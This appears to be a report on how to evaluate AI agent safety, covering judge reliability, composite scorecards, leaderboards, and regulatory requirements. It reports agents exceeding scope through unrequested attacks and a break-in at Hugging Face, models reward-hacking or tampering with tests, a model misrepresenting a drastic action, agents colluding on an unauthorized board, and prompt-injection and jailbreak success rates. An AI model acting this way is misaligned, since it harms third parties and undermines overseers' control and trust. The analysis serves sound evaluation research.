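To make the scenarios more believable, the team moved opportunities for misconduct later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material. As a side effect, some models took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative, apparently because they missed the opportunity. A drop in bad behaviour after such a change may mean that the model is safer than it seemed or that the test has become easier to pass by accident, and evaluators can find out which only by reading the transcripts.

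Another remedy is to use parts of the real system. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that runs the target inside an actual coding product, such as Claude Code, with its real instructions and tools. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code. They then showed a judge an audit beside a genuine conversation and measured how often it picked the audit as the real one. The rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. The rate at which models cheated on their tasks didn't change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about earlier results on cheating, but it isn't conclusive, because the judge could still usually identify the audits.

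The evaluator should test Larch with the company's actual instructions and a copy of an old mailbox with the names changed. She should also report how often Larch mentions being tested. She should keep those runs in the results, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the most dangerous.

### Checking the judge

An evaluator can answer some questions from the tool log without a judge. If the log shows that the payroll file left the company, Larch failed. The evaluator does need a judge for questions such as whether Larch misled the manager about what it had done.

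Judge models make many mistakes on long transcripts. In the joint exercise, one judge model disagreed with human markers on 15% to 36% of runs, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than the humans. One treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless, and another recorded that an agent had begun a harmful task but still labelled the run an outright refusal.

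Two people who judged 160 runs from *ForesightSafety-SAGE* gave the same verdict 80% of the time. The main judge matched an individual person's verdict 78% of the time, and matched both people in 85% of the cases where they agreed. Part of the judge's apparent error therefore comes from runs that people also find hard to classify.

Overall agreement can hide the most serious mistake, which is marking a severe failure as minor or as a pass. Gautam and colleagues compared small judges with a frontier model and counted how often this happened. The smallest judge made this mistake 44% of the time, and two larger ones about 10%. The frontier model downgraded its own earlier verdict in this way 4% of the time.

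False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose Larch fails in 5% of runs, and the judge correctly classifies 90% of failures and 90% of safe runs. It will flag 14% of all runs, and about two thirds of the flagged runs will be safe. The evaluator can correct this by having a person check every flagged run. To estimate how many failures the judge missed, she also needs a person to check a random sample of the runs it passed. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and found a rank correlation of 0.86 between their scores and those of their best judge. That supports the choice of judge, but 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours leave only three or four per behaviour.

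### Small changes that move the result

Cautious instructions lowered the unsafe rate for most models in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, though they helped much less when the agent faced misleading information. When Jia and colleagues raised the conversation limit from four turns to ten on a set of 180 scenarios, the unsafe rate rose from 43% to 49% overall, and from 63% to 80% for failures that build up over many steps.

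The model that runs the conversation also affects the scores. Gupta and colleagues gave the same scenarios to several such models. One of the instructed quirks raised scores by about six points with most of them, but by only one point with GPT-5. An evaluator who used only GPT-5 to run the conversations could have concluded that the quirk barely existed.

Token budgets can matter just as much. On AISI's ranges, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. In the joint exercise, only one model was tested at two limits on the harder benchmark. Doubling its limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference, because it spent the extra tokens unproductively. A result under a tight limit may therefore understate one model's abilities much more than another's.

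Scores from two evaluations are comparable only if the scenarios, auditor, judge, settings and number of runs match. Gautam and colleagues treat changing any of these as creating a new measuring instrument. Even under identical settings, an auditor that adapts to the target's answers will hold a different conversation with each model. Bloom can instead send every model the same single message, which makes scores easier to compare but leaves out the long conversation the evaluator wanted to test.

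### Averages over scenarios

An evaluator ends up with hundreds of runs to summarize and usually averages them. The average can hide failures, just as a scorecard's average can.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE*'s overall rate of 47.1% combines subcategories with very different results. The rate for misleading information was 77.9%, while models did much better when they had to stop on request or stay within explicit permissions. The overall rate also depends on how many scenarios cover each risk. The 180 scenarios used to compare conversation lengths deliberately included extra cases of two difficult risks. If the other 14 subcategories had roughly equal numbers of scenarios, giving all 16 the same weight would lower the four-turn rate from 43% to about 35%.

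Petri reports an average for each dimension across all its seeds. In the January 2026 results, each model faced 181 seeds with two auditors, and three judges scored every transcript. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model that behaved as badly as possible on two seeds and perfectly on the rest would average 0.011. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on the largely arbitrary number of seeds that could bring out the behaviour.

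Averaging each dimension separately can also hide a combination of failures, even when the test could find it. Anthropic's researchers read transcripts of xAI's Grok 4 and found that it would take a drastic step nobody had requested and then misrepresent it when the user asked. Separate averages for initiative and deception can't show that both happened in the same conversation. An evaluator can easily fix this by counting the runs in which both scores are high.

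Gautam and colleagues report the share of scenarios that end in the most severe kind of failure alongside the average score. On their pack of eight scenarios, a model with one such failure and seven perfect results would still average 87.5 out of 100. Seah and colleagues recommend separate pass rates for each type of scenario, since a single overall rate is hard to interpret when refusing is right for some tasks and wrong for others. For Larch, the first line of the results should give the number of runs in which the payroll file reached the stranger, then the total number of runs.

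## Comparing scorecards with integrated results and incidents

The evaluator now has Larch's composite score, 79, and the share of runs in which Larch sent the payroll file to a stranger. She needs both results for many models to learn whether a better composite usually goes with fewer failures of that kind.

### How to test the connection

A direct test has five steps:

1. Choose models from several developers and fix each one's version, instructions, tools and filters.
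2. Run the scorecard on these exact systems, and keep the component scores as well as the composite.
3. Put the same systems through a set of scenarios and record how often each one fails.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the composite and the share of runs without a failure.
5. Check on a fresh group of models whether any component predicts the failure rates better than the composite does.

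The fresh group guards against mistaking a chance match for a real relationship. Suppose Larch leaks the payroll file in 12% of runs, Maple in 4% and Alder in 6%. The composite ranks Larch first, and its rank correlation with safety in this scenario is −0.5. The deception scores put all three models in the right order, but an unrelated component would do so one time in six, and at least one of four unrelated components would do so 52% of the time. Even with 12 models and eight unrelated components, at least one component would show a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, more than half the time.

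Twelve models are also too few to show how well the composite predicts results in the scenarios. An observed correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.87, so the composite could be a very good guide to those results or nearly useless. With 50 unrelated models, the interval would narrow to about 0.39 to 0.75.

Noise in either set of results pulls the correlation down:

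observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the composite × reliability of the failure rates)

Reliability is the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from real differences between models. If it is 0.9 for the composite and 0.5 for the failure rates, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.54. An evaluator who gives each model only a few runs could therefore blame the scorecard for a weak correlation caused by noise in her own scenarios.

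Even a perfect correlation would show only how the models rank, and the top-ranked model might still fail in a fifth of its runs.

She can't save money by collecting developers' own figures, because developers measure different things. A VentureBeat comparison of published prompt injection results lists 129 browser environments among Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, while OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on an internal evaluation of connectors. The published comparisons closest to the five-step test all differ from it in some way.

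### Four explanations for a disagreement

If a model does well on a scorecard and badly in a scenario, the evaluator should find out why before she blames the scorecard.

| Explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Different test conditions | Match the versions, safeguards and limits, then repeat both tests |
| Masked failure | Look for a component score that already showed the problem |
| Coverage gap | Look for any component that tested the behaviour |
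| Interaction gap | Test each condition alone, then together |

Test conditions come first because a mismatch in them can look like any of the other three. The interaction check takes the most work. Suppose Larch leaks data in 4% of runs when it has private files but only staff can write to it. Suppose it also misbehaves in 3% of runs when strangers can write to it but the files are public. If the two causes acted independently, about 7% of runs would fail when Larch has private files and strangers can write to it. A failure rate of 30% would be good evidence of an interaction.

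Masked failures can occur inside an integrated test as well. Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)* ranks agents on simulated airline customer service. The third-ranked agent has an overall safety score of 0.96 and a harm score of 0.21, the lowest in the top ten. The published figures fit this formula:

overall safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

The harm score therefore seems to measure how mild an agent's violations are when they happen. This agent's violations are apparently serious, but its compliance score of 0.95 means they are rare, which keeps the total high. An airline might accept that for seat changes, but a company with a payroll file probably wouldn't, and it couldn't see the problem from the overall score alone.

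### Two leaderboards with some of the same models

The nearest thing to the five-step test comes from a security vendor. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) publishes two top tens each month, one for resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections (CASI) and one for resistance in multi-step agent scenarios (ARS). Some models appear in both, which makes it possible to calculate a rank correlation:

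| 2026 | Models in both top tens | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| March | 8 | 0.52 |
| April | 7 | 0.82 |
| May | 8 | 0.57 |
| June | 8 | 0.79 |
| July | 7 | 0.96 |
| August | 4 | 0.00 |

Five of the six figures are clearly positive. The sixth, August's, is based on four models, which could produce almost any value by chance. But the six figures aren't separate tests, because F5 seems to have carried old results forward. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same agentic score, 94.57, in every table from November 2025 to June 2026.

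Calculating from the overlap also leaves out the most interesting cases, models that do well on one list and terribly on the other. Microsoft's Phi-4 made the agentic top ten in June with 87.34 but missed the other list, where 64.33 was enough for tenth place. Phi-4 is a weak model, so it may resist some agentic attacks because it can't carry out the steps. Claude Sonnet 5 led the agentic list in July with 98.26 but was absent in August, when the tenth-place score was 83.09. The top ten doesn't show whether its score fell by more than 15 points or F5 didn't score it that month.

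Some of the disagreement probably comes from changes in the tests. Between May and June, Qwen3.5-397B fell from 92.37 to 77.58 on the prompt-attack index and rose slightly on the agentic one. Two other models in the same family also dropped sharply on the prompt-attack index. F5 Labs sometimes adds new attacks to that index, which would explain the simultaneous drops better than a sudden change in three released models would.

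In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with their own methods. On OpenAI's scheming evaluations, its o3 model was one of the two best performers, while o4-mini did poorly. Anthropic had an automated auditor hold thousands of long simulated conversations and also rated o3 well above o4-mini. OpenAI added that each model did unusually well or badly on particular tests, which an overall comparison of two models would hide.

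These results are modest evidence that resistance to attack carries over from short prompts to agent tasks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* similarly found a correlation of 0.72 between chat refusals and harmful agent tasks. This evidence doesn't support the same claim about a composite score that mixes refusals with bias, privacy and calibration.

### Ordinary prompts and persistent attackers

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, notes that several frontier models earned AILuminate grades of "Good" or "Very Good" under standard use, but that safety performance fell for every model tested with jailbreaks. This alone doesn't show that the standard grades rank models wrongly, since every model's performance could fall by the same amount, leaving the ranking unchanged.

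In a test by Cisco, which sells AI security products, the drop was far from equal. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares attacks that use one message with attacks that continue over a conversation:

| Model | Single-turn attack success | Multi-turn attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |

The order stays the same, but the gap grows from about half a point in single-turn tests to 13.5 points in conversation. Extra attempts alone don't explain this. At the single-turn rates, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 10% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 13% against GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 is evidently more vulnerable in conversation than its single-turn score suggests.

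This result and the AILuminate one both reflect differences in test conditions. Those differences become a coverage gap when a buyer treats a grade based on single prompts as evidence of how a system would handle a persistent attacker. MLCommons doesn't claim that the grade shows this.

Conditions can affect results more than the choice of model does. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's published rates of successful prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 range from 0% to 78.6% depending on the surface, the part of a product through which the attack arrives. A scorecard with one entry for "prompt injection" has to either choose one surface, which leaves out the others, or average over several, which could hide a serious failure.

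### Gray Swan's results by model

Gray Swan's tracker tests misuse safeguards, prompt injection and reward hacking separately, so its results can show whether the three produce the same ranking. For three models released in November 2026, misuse and reward hacking agree:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
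| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Lower is better in every column of these Gray Swan results. The agreement is weak evidence because there are only three models, two of them from the same developer.

A separate test of misuse safeguards shows the same pattern across developers. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models in July 2026, looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk domain. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 448 for Grok 4.5. On Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, iAfrica reports, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. The two tests used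 different model versions, so their results can be compared by developer but not by model.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on prompt injection, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. But OpenAI and Anthropic filled the first seven places on reward hacking. A company whose agent reads mail from strangers could therefore reasonably pick a different model from one whose agent writes code unsupervised.

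The two rankings agree more closely on the weakest models. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst on reward hacking. Prompt injection attacks compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An average of the two tests might reliably identify the weakest models but be a poor guide to the best one.

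Models from the same developer can behave very differently, so a developer's name isn't a safe substitute for a model's own results. Among Google's models, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of reward-hacking runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

The injection and misuse rates also aren't directly comparable, because the injection rates count success within 15 attacks and the misuse rates count success in a single attempt. If attempts were independent, Astra's 1.4% chemical misuse rate would rise to 19% over 15 attempts, so Argon's 2.3% injection rate isn't the worse result, even though the number is higher. If the two figures were averaged without conversion, the composite would partly reflect differences in test conditions.

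Ubicloud, a cloud company, rated open models more favourably than Gray Swan did, using a composite that gives five dimensions equal weight. It found that they match the frontier baseline on established benchmarks such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Coverage can't fully explain the difference, because Ubicloud's composite also includes prompt injection. More likely, the results differ because Ubicloud used published prompts, which developers can train against, while Gray Swan uses private ones drawn from recent attacks. Running both sets of prompts on the same open models would show whether this is the reason.

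### Unrequested attacks in simulation

One AISI test comes much closer to measuring what an agent does on its own initiative. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that in a full simulation, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. AISI ran Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

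The two models rank in the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

Both results can be true. Suppose Astra misbehaves in 1% of ordinary coding tasks and Sol in 2% (invented rates), and both misbehave in cyber tasks at the rates AISI found. If cyber tasks make up 1% of the total, Astra's overall rate is 1.3% and Sol's is 2.0%. Astra's rate stays lower until cyber tasks exceed about 4% of the total. An average over tens of thousands of tasks could thus favour the model that is nearly five times as likely to complete an attack in the rare setting where it matters most. That would be a masked failure if the average included a separate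 cyber score, and a coverage gap if it didn't.

AISI's figure also combines how often a model attempts the attack with how often its attempts succeed. If both models had tried the attack in 40% of runs, Astra would have needed to succeed in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16% to produce the reported rates. Astra is the more capable model, so some of the difference may come from ability. Completed attacks matter most to the people who own the targets, but a developer would need the number of attempts to know what to fix.

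AISI tested Astra without a safeguard that OpenAI built for the product, so customers can't take 29.2% as an estimate of how often the released system would attack somebody. The figure is better evidence of what Astra might do when the safeguard misses something. To find out whether this is also an interaction gap, AISI or OpenAI would have to vary the classifiers, the task and the agent's freedom separately.

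The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions whether Astra is better aligned at all. It argues that OpenAI released the two models less than two months apart and plausibly trained them in similar ways, so the company would have had to correct serious reward hacking very quickly. This gives some reason for doubt, but it relies on guesses about training that outsiders can't check. Astra may also recognize some of the evaluations as tests, a more concrete limitation that OpenAI itself points out.

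A scorecard built on refusals could not have predicted the attack, because nobody requested it and so there was nothing to refuse.

### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) traces the attack to OpenAI agents taking part in an internal evaluation. *Your AIs Don't Do What You Want*, a LessWrong post about the incident, identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit real vulnerabilities, so OpenAI had reduced both models' tendency to refuse cyber requests.

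METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

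Published tests had already found the underlying behaviour. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that tampered with tests or scoring code to get a better result. A page from NIST explains how models come to exploit loopholes in evaluations. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, May 2026) tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering a function used in the evaluation. It chained some tasks together to imitate longer work.

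AISI's test is the closest component test because it was specifically for cheating in cyber evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic used shortcuts or prohibited actions on tasks with explicit rules. GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%. Someone who read these results before running ExploitGym would have had good reason to expect rule-breaking, though probably not a break-in at another company.

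Tests of misuse safeguards had almost no bearing on the incident. FAR.AI's test, published later the same month, covers people who try to talk a model into helping them, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a clean record in it. In the incident, OpenAI had asked for hacking and deliberately lowered the refusals. FAR.AI presents its standard as a minimum, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says only that Sol withstood the attacks tried.

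The incident doesn't refute the company grades either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI second of nine companies, with 2.28 out of 4 according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The reviewers used evidence only up to 3 June, more than a month before the attack. eWeek cautions that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

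Masking is the least convincing of the four explanations here. OpenAI hadn't released the more capable model, so no public composite could have hidden a bad score for it. Refusal scorecards had a coverage gap, and the test conditions differed because these agents ran with reduced refusals, unlike the product customers use. An interaction gap is also plausible, because the agents combined a habit of gaming evaluations with hacking skill and a way to communicate, and testing one agent alone couldn't have shown what hundreds would do together. But nobody has published runs that remove these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

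The incident disproves any claim that a model with strong misuse safeguards can't cause serious harm as an agent. But one incident can't show that scorecards fail in general, because that depends on how often high-scoring and low-scoring systems cause incidents. If high-scoring models caused one incident in 10,000 evaluations and low-scoring models caused one in 1,000, both groups would have incidents, but the scorecard would still have identified a tenfold difference in risk. The 700 agents also aren't independent pieces of evidence, because they were exchanging messages during a single event.

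Incident databases can't supply the missing rates. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. This 55% rise could reflect more dangerous systems, more use of the same systems or more press attention. The database's editors rely on published accounts, which favour English-language media and well-known companies. OpenAI's agents were caught and the company published a report, but a less open developer with the same problem might not appear in any count.

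### Whether more components would help

Defenders of scorecards can reply that these cases call for better scorecards. After the Hugging Face incident, any publisher could add a test of reward hacking or of cheating in cyber evaluations. When Artificial Analysis introduced its index, it warned that recent incidents show models pursuing their goals persistently and with harmful side effects. It plans to add tests of tool calls, which could cover some of that behaviour.

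The reply is right about coverage gaps, and adding a component is usually the easiest way to close one. But the reply doesn't address masking, which gets worse as components are added. In an equally weighted average of Gray Swan's 17 benchmarks, Grok 4.7's cheating in half its reward-hacking runs would lower its score by only about three points out of 100. If a publisher responds to the incident by adding a reward-hacking test but reports only the new average, the scorecard will cover reward hacking but still mask the failure.

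Integrated evaluation, like a scorecard, can close an interaction gap only if somebody first thinks of the combination to test, such as many agents with a possible channel between them. A week-long trial of one office assistant wouldn't have revealed what 1,200 agents would do with a shared message board.

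## Reporting the result and using it for a decision

The company that wants Larch as its office assistant now has a composite of 79, four component scores and the results of some simulated office work. The person signing the contract may decide differently depending on which of these she sees.

### A one-page report

Suppose the company has blocked private files from leaving by email, and the evaluator has rerun the payroll scenario with the block in place. She hasn't tested the supplier fraud, in which false bank details divert a later payment. Before seeing any scores, she set a minimum of 70 for every component.

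| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Systems tested | Components: Larch alone, without tools. Payroll scenario: the full office assistant |
| Composite | 79 (77 to 81), equal weights, first of three |
| Biological misuse | 94 (90 to 97) |
| Privacy | 92 (87 to 95) |
| Harmless requests answered | 92 (87 to 95) |
| Deception (worst category) | 38 (32 to 45), below the minimum of 70 |
| Rank under other weights | Second if deception has more than 31% of the weight, third above 37% |
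| Payroll scenario | No leaks in 300 runs, so the true rate could still be 1% |
| Not tested | Sycophancy; a stranger's email combined with editable supplier records and unreviewed payments |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. They account for chance in which prompts the benchmark contains, but not for the judge's mistakes. Maple's composite of 76 has an interval of 73 to 79. If the evaluator treats the two models' answers as independent, the interval for Larch's three-point lead runs from about −1 to 7, so the lead may be due to chance even under equal weights.

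To find where the ranking changes, she gives deception a weight of d and splits the rest equally. Larch averages 92.7 on the other three components and Maple 76.7, so they tie when:

92.7(1 − d) + 38d = 76.7(1 − d) + 74d

This gives a d of about 0.31. A buyer who thinks deception deserves a third of the weight can see that she should prefer Maple, without recalculating anything.

The same results invite different decisions depending on how much of the page the buyer gets:

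| What the buyer sees | Decision it invites |
|---|---|
| The rank | Buy Larch |
| The composites with their intervals | Treat Larch and Maple as tied and buy the cheaper one |
| The component scores | Buy Maple, or keep Larch for work where deception would do little harm |
| The whole report | Buy Maple, and don't let it pay invoices until someone has tested the supplier fraud |

The last decision applies to Maple even though the report is about Larch. The untested combination comes from how the company set up its office, so it affects any model used for the job.

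### Setting minimum levels

The company should set a minimum level in every severe category, based on the loss it can tolerate rather than on current models' scores. Suppose strangers send the assistant 20 messages a month asking for staff data, and the owner would accept one payroll leak in ten years. That is one leak in 2,400 messages. To show with 95% confidence that the model leaks no more often than that, the evaluator would need about 7,200 runs without a leak, and she has 300. Testing the model therefore can't show that it is as safe as the owner wants, which is a good reason to rely on the block and test that instead.

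The interval also matters when a score is compared with a minimum. Larch's deception score is clearly below the minimum of 70, but the intervals for Maple's 74 (68 to 80) and Alder's 69 (62 to 75) both include 70. A fairer rule has three outcomes: a model passes if its whole interval is above the minimum, fails if its whole interval is below it, and otherwise takes more tests. If Maple kept scoring 74, about 500 prompts would be enough for it to pass. In a severe category, a company that can't wait for more tests should treat an undecided result as a failure.

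The right minimum also depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a sandboxed pilot to real use, with stricter requirements for agents that act alone. It notes that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The company could therefore let an agent draft payments for the manager to approve, even if it isn't reliable enough to make payments by itself.

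### Princeton's separate safety score

Rabanser and his colleagues at Princeton follow part of this advice on their own dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. It ranks 15 agents by an overall reliability score, which is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Safety appears in its own column and doesn't count towards that score.

The team gives two different reasons for this. In the paper, Rabanser and colleagues call safety violations a "tail phenomenon". An agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm in the other 1%. Averaging safety with other qualities would obscure that risk, so they treat safety as a hard constraint. The only reason given in the dashboard's notes, Princeton University's *Methodology*, is that safety concerns broken rules, while the other scores concern how reliably an agent performs its tasks.

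The paper's reason is more useful to someone building a scorecard, because it applies to any average, including the one in the safety score. As in Princeton's airline results, that score combines how often an agent breaks rules with how severe the violations are. The severity weights are 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent with one high-severity violation in 100 tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with four low-severity ones. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. If so, high-severity violations should count for far more than four times as much as low-severity ones.

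Rounding also hides violations. In Princeton University's *Safety on GAIA*, which covers 12 agents doing general assistant tasks, nine agents have a safety score of 1.00, but their severity scores show that six of those nine broke at least one rule. A count of violations at each level of severity would be clearer.

The separate safety column helps. Two agents on the main dashboard tie on reliability at 0.76, but one broke a rule in 16% of its tasks and the other in 3%. If the team had averaged safety in as a fourth component, the two agents' totals would have differed by only 0.02. However, the leaderboard lists the agent with more violations higher and doesn't mark any agent as below a minimum, so readers have to apply the hard constraint themselves.

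### Cheap tests as triggers

Benchmarks can also decide which models get expensive tests. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes such a system for the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of serious harm across society. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study, but the proposal is Vanschoren's own and not the Centre's position. It works in two tiers:

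1. Every general-purpose model takes low-cost capability tests, together with quick tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control.
2. Models above a capability threshold, and those meant for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis, take targeted safety benchmarks on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Models that score below the threshold and raise no red flags in the first tier would generally skip the second tier. Regulators would then classify a model by both its capabilities and the harmful tendencies it showed, which Vanschoren calls a dual trigger. He argues that "a simple numerical score will not suffice" for a complete risk profile, because human attackers may find weaknesses that fixed benchmarks miss.

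The savings could be large. Suppose 5 models in 100 are dangerous, and the first tier flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the others. About 24 models in 100 would go on to the expensive tests. On average, the first tier would miss one dangerous model for every 200 models tested, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the missed model could do.

A company buying an assistant should decide whether to run integrated tests based on the assistant's permissions as well as its capability. Larch needed only a mailbox and access to staff records, not exceptional ability, to send the payroll file to a stranger. Any assistant that reads messages from strangers and can send files or money should get integrated tests, however good its scores are.

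### What the EU code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and providers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission starts enforcing the underlying rules.

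The code doesn't let a provider rely on benchmarks alone. Signatories must run state-of-the-art evaluations with methods suited to the model and the risk, and must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. The code lists benchmarks as one example of a method, along with red teaming, human uplift studies and simulations. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers must also draw out the model's abilities as fully as likely misusers could, and in ways that match its expected use.

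The most important rule for interacting risks is the one for accepting a model. It requires a provider to determine that each systemic risk is acceptable and that the overall systemic risk is too, with a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and safeguards. A model can therefore fail even if each risk is acceptable on its own. But the rule contains no formula for the overall risk, and providers describe and justify their own method. A provider could probably write a paragraph claiming that its risks don't interact, and the rule's strictness would then depend on how strictly the regulator judged that claim.

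The code requires a provider to send the EU's AI Office a report before putting a model on the market. The report must include all relevant evaluation results, how the provider scored them, a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

Scorecard publishers could copy that last requirement with almost no effort. Five random answers from Larch's deception test would almost certainly include a failure, and a reader could see whether Larch had lied about money or only flattered someone's poetry. Larch fails the biological-misuse test 6% of the time, so five random answers from it would have only a 27% chance of including a failure. When failures are rare, publishers should add some of the worst answers and label them as such. The code similarly calls for any individual run that materially changes the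 understanding of a risk.

The chapter covers models, not the products that other companies build with them, though providers should consider foreseeable uses and software. The people who led the drafting assumed its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement reproduced on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter doesn't require the small company that connects Larch to a mailbox to test for dangerous combinations, even though that connection creates one.

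### Making a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The code similarly requires a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and a description of the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

A safety case can use separate and integrated tests together without converting them to a common scale. For the office assistant, part of it might look like this:

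| Claim | Separate tests | Integrated tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger can't get staff records | Privacy score of 92 | No leaks in 300 runs with the block | Supported, unless someone labels a private file as public |
| The manager can trust Larch's account of its work | Deception score of 38 | None | Contradicted |
| Larch won't pay a fraudster | None | None | Unsupported |

The composite score of 79 doesn't appear because none of the claims depends on it. A scorecard leaves out the untested combination, but here it appears as a claim without evidence, so the company will notice this before it approves payments.

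The people who write a safety case usually want to release the product. They also choose its claims, so the supplier fraud can be missing from a safety case as easily as from a scorecard. Outside reviewers reduce this risk. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes the code's rule that independent evaluators must assess the model unless the provider has already shown it to be comparably safe to another model or can't secure any evaluators after reasonable efforts. Safety cases are also slow to read and hard to compare. A buyer with ten candidates could reasonably use component scores and minimum levels to choose two, then ask for a safety case for each.

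### Whether the benchmarks deserve this trust

All these methods depend on the underlying benchmarks. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, October 2025) introduces BenchRisk, which rates benchmarks by how well they protect users from drawing wrong conclusions about a model. It examines 26 benchmarks and lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead people and 196 ways to make this less likely or less serious.

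BenchRisk gives each failure mode a starting likelihood of 1 and a severity between 0 and 1, and a benchmark earns points for reducing either. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts this, which cuts the likelihood to 0.3 and the risk (likelihood times severity) from 0.8 to 0.24, so it earns 0.56 points. BenchRisk then converts the points to a score from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity (how well a benchmark stays useful over time).

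All 26 benchmarks had significant risk in at least one dimension. Several are components of the scorecards described earlier:

| Benchmark | Mean of five dimensions | Lowest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 74 | 51 (comprehensiveness) |
| BBQ | 49 | 0 (longevity) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 40 | 11 (longevity) |
| Anthropic Red Team | 30 | 5 (longevity) |

BenchRisk is also a composite, but it reports both the mean and the minimum, which is a good way to keep the mean from hiding a low score. BBQ, for example, has a respectable mean but a minimum of zero.

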